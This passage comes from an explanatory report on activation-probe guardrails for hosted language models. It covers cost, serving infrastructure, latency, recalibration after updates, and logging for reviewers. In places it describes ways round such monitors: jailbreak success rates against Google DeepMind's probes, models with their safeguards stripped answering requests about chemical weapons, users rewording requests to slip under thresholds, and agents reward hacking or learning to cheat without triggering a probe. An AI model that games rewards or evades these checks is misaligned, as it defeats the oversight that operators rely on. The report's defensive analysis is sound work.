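It also used less than a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that reads every exchange in full, and an eighth of the computation of a two-stage system without probes. If the larger second-stage classifier uses as much computation per exchange as the one that reads everything, and the probe uses none, the probe would have to pass on no more than 2.5 per cent of exchanges to achieve the first saving.

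Google DeepMind's probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) are designed to detect a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from legitimate security work. The review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares this project with Anthropic's. Both use a probe first and a language model for uncertain cases, but Google DeepMind's probes use only the user's input, while Anthropic's system evaluates the input and the reply together. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time against every method that Google DeepMind tried, which may be often enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

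These projects show that probes can work at the scale of a commercial service. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses them to flag problems before an answer reaches the user. A company that hosts open-weight models could copy the design, but it would have to build a probe for each model it serves. Baseten alone offers four models through Microsoft's Foundry platform.

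### Getting activations out of the server

A researcher can read activations from Gemma 3 27B on their own machine with a few lines of Python. Commercial hosts use specialised serving software, which processes many requests at once and normally discards activations once the next layer has used them. Running a guardrail there requires changing the software to keep the activations the guardrail needs and match them to the right request.

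*Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire studied an earlier Kimi model with a trillion parameters by making its own copy of an inference server and adding code to collect activations. The engineers kept their changes small, which makes the copy easier to maintain because the changes have to be carried over each time the original software is updated.

New architectures can also break the code. Kimi K3 has 69 layers with one kind of attention and 24 with another, and LMSYS reports that its design departs from convention almost everywhere serving software makes assumptions. Its Attention Residuals feature presumably changes how later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. If so, "the residual stream at layer 40" may not mean quite the same thing in Kimi K3 as in Gemma 3, and a builder would have to decide again which vector to read.

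A server can easily average over tokens, as the TPC does, by keeping a running sum of the token vectors and a count of the tokens. But to save time, many servers reuse stored results when requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt or the earlier turns of a chat. The model then doesn't recompute the residual-stream vectors for those tokens. Unless the server has also stored their sum, the probe gets an average over only the new tokens, which could differ a lot from the averages it was trained on. A probe that uses only the last token avoids this problem.

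Storage limits what a builder can keep for later training. One token's vector at one layer of Gemma 3 27B takes 10,752 bytes at 16-bit precision. For 100,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each, that is about 1.1 terabytes. Keeping only each request's average vector reduces this to about 1.1 gigabytes, but the builder can't use the averages to try a probe that treats tokens separately.

### Latency and the choice of layer

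A probe that reads the prompt at layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B can classify it when the model is about halfway through processing it, before the user sees any reply. According to a podcast description on Podverse, Goodfire's probes add "near-zero latency". This is a vendor's claim, but it is plausible for the probe itself, which needs very little computation.

The second check adds more delay. If the operator holds back the reply until that check finishes, only flagged sessions wait, but with an 8.7 per cent false alarm rate that would include about one safe session in eleven. The operator could instead start sending the reply and cut it off if the second check confirms the flag, but the user may already have read something harmful. Stopping late is worse for an agent that can run commands, because deleting a file or sending an email can't be undone.

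According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes read all layers, while Google DeepMind's read one in the middle. Reading all layers removes the need to search for the best one. But the server then has to collect 333,312 numbers per token from Gemma 3 27B instead of 5,376, and the probe can't produce a result until the last layer has run. Hosts may reasonably prefer a single layer if it works nearly as well on a validation set.

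### When the model changes

A host may replace a model with a new version, compress it further to save memory, or serve a copy that a customer has fine-tuned. Each change can alter the activations, so even a probe that transfers well may need a new threshold.

A small shift in a probe's scores can more than triple its false alarms, even if it still ranks requests as well as before. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve and the operator has chosen a threshold that 1 per cent of them exceed. If fine-tuning raises all of these scores by half a standard deviation, 3.4 per cent will exceed the threshold. After any update, the operator should at least rerun a fixed set of harmless requests and reset the threshold.

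Fitting a new probe takes less time than checking that it works, because checking requires labelled examples that resemble real traffic. Goodfire found its signal for reward hacking by subtracting the average activations of one group of simple, synthetic code examples from those of another. Fireworks AI, another model host, fitted the J-lens to Kimi K3 with 14 passages, and fitted a separate one for a Qwen model.

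Training a model against a probe is a more serious kind of update. Booth describes a technique, announced by Goodfire in November 2026, that uses a probe's signal to reduce a model's reward when the model cheats. So far Goodfire has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. A model trained this way may cheat less, but it could also learn to cheat without producing the signal. Either way, a host that monitors the finished model with the same probe would see fewer flags, so it would need a separate check to tell which had happened, such as human review of a random sample of unflagged sessions.

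### Who can leave the guardrail out

Open weights do not include the host's guardrail. The probe is a separate file, and the code that acts on its score is part of the server, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave out both. Baseten's users can also switch hosts without running the model themselves, since Hugging Face (2026) lists Baseten among a growing number of providers to choose from on a model's page.

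In May 2026, the Financial Times showed what open models from Google and Meta can do without their built-in safeguards. It tested altered versions with the AI-safety company Alice, as reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. A version of Gemma 3 answered requests involving chemical weapons, card fraud and child sexual abuse. The article describes individual answers but doesn't show how often the altered model complied or how useful its answers were. Alice sells safety data and training to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the result.

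Google told the newspaper that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own carefully before release. The creator of one tool for altering models said people had used it to make more than 3,500 versions, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

An activation probe might still work on a model whose refusals have been removed, but the people who removed them have no reason to install one. The guardrail would help only if they or their customers used a host that required it.

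Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. The model then lacks that knowledge wherever it runs, until someone trains it back in. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering the data this way could leave a model too naive to recognise malicious use. If he is right, filtering could also weaken the signal that a probe depends on.

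Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that banning open-source models would be futile and that society should prepare for people to use powerful ones without guardrails. Someone determined to misuse a model the size of Gemma 3 can already run it without guardrails. Kimi K3 is, for now, too large for most people to run without a host, so a guardrail on the main hosts would cover a much larger share of its use than of Gemma 3's.

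The limit matters far less for reward hacking, because a company that uses an agent to fix its software wants to know if the agent cheated and has no reason to look for an unmonitored host. Goodfire's service seems best suited to customers like this, who are monitoring their own agents.

### Logs and reviewers

On Microsoft Foundry, Baseten promises to store no prompts or responses. A probe can still block a request there, because it works while the model is running. But unless flagged sessions are exempt, reviewers couldn't later see what caused a flag or judge whether it was right, so nobody could measure the false alarm rate on real traffic or retrain the probe on its mistakes. Storing the activations instead would largely defeat the purpose of the promise, since they contain much of the information in the text.

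A host could record only the score, the threshold, the probe version and the position of the highest-scoring token. This would be enough to detect a sudden rise in flags after an update, but not to explain it. If customers agree to store flagged sessions, a reviewer could use the recorded position to go straight to the step where the score peaked.

No deployed guardrail appears to show neuron-level explanations to users, reviewers or customers. The closest examples explain something other than neurons. Goodfire, for example, explains its reward-hacking signal, a direction in the activations, through the internet passages that activate it most. One passage is about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. These passages help show that the direction represents cheating in general, but they don't explain why the probe flagged a particular session.

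For a particular session, the J-lens readout from Fireworks AI gives a ranked list of the words most closely associated with the model's internal state at a chosen token and layer. A reviewer could read the list, but Fireworks AI demonstrated it on ten research examples, not as part of a guardrail.

Named SAE features have come closer to being a product. Goodfire built a decision tree for its earlier Ember platform from three features of Llama 3.1 8B, including "business expansion". The tree classified the sentiment of financial text with 75 per cent accuracy. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists a Llama 3.3 70B feature labelled "malicious purposes, activities, code, actors". A language model wrote that label, and the page is designed for researchers looking up features, not reviewers assessing a flagged request.

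In a two-stage system, the easiest explanation to provide is the second model's written reasoning. OpenAI says developers can review the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard to understand its decisions. This reasoning covers only the second model's verdict, not why the probe flagged the request. It may also be incomplete, since a model can reach a conclusion for reasons it doesn't write down. Still, a reviewer can compare it with the policy and the request, which isn't possible with a list of numbered neurons.

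Operators also have a reason to withhold detailed explanations from the person who made the request. Someone who learns which words or features caused a flag can reword the request until its score falls below the threshold. An internal reviewer could see the full record, while the user gets only a general reason and a way to appeal.
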